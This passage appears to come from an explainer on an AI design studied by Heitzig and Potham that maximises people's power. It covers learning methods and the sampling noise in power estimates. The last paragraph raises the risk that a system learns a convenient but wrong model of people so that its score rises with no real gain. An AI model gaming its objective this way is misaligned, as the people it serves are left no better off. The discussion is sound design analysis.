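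Their own objective avoids part of the problem, because it gives the system one score per moment. A Bellman equation then holds if ρ, the aversion to uncertainty, is 1. In a small world that never returns to an earlier state, the system can work backwards from the end, because power depends only on what happens later. A designer could replace the score with the lowest level of power at each moment and keep this advantage. The system would then have the same fault as the one that always gave Ana and Ben 1 each, because letting people take turns would not raise its score.

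In larger worlds the system has to learn, and the method Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025 does this in two phases. First the system learns how each person would pursue each goal if they expected it to do the least helpful thing it hasn't ruled out. It then learns people's capabilities and its own policy together. Every change in the policy changes what people can attain, which changes the reward and may change the policy again. They expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less certain about the second, because its updates are not guaranteed to bring the estimates closer to a stable answer. The second phase did work in their locked-door experiment, which included only one person.

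Another problem is that there may be too many possible goals to check, in which case the system can test a random sample and scale up the result. Suppose there are a million goals and it tests 1,000. For someone who is sure to attain any goal in half the list, the typical error in estimated power is about 0.05 bits. For someone who can attain 1% of the list, it is about 0.45 bits. Someone who can attain only 100 goals has 6.6 bits of power, but about 90% of samples would contain none of those goals. The least powerful people therefore have the noisiest estimates, which makes a maximin system even more likely to help the wrong person. Heitzig and Potham left methods for estimating power in large worlds to a follow-up paper.

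They also warn that training might produce a world model that is convenient but wrong, especially about how people behave. The risk is serious for maximin because a single person often determines the score. If the system learned to overestimate what the least powerful person could do, its score would rise without anyone gaining power.
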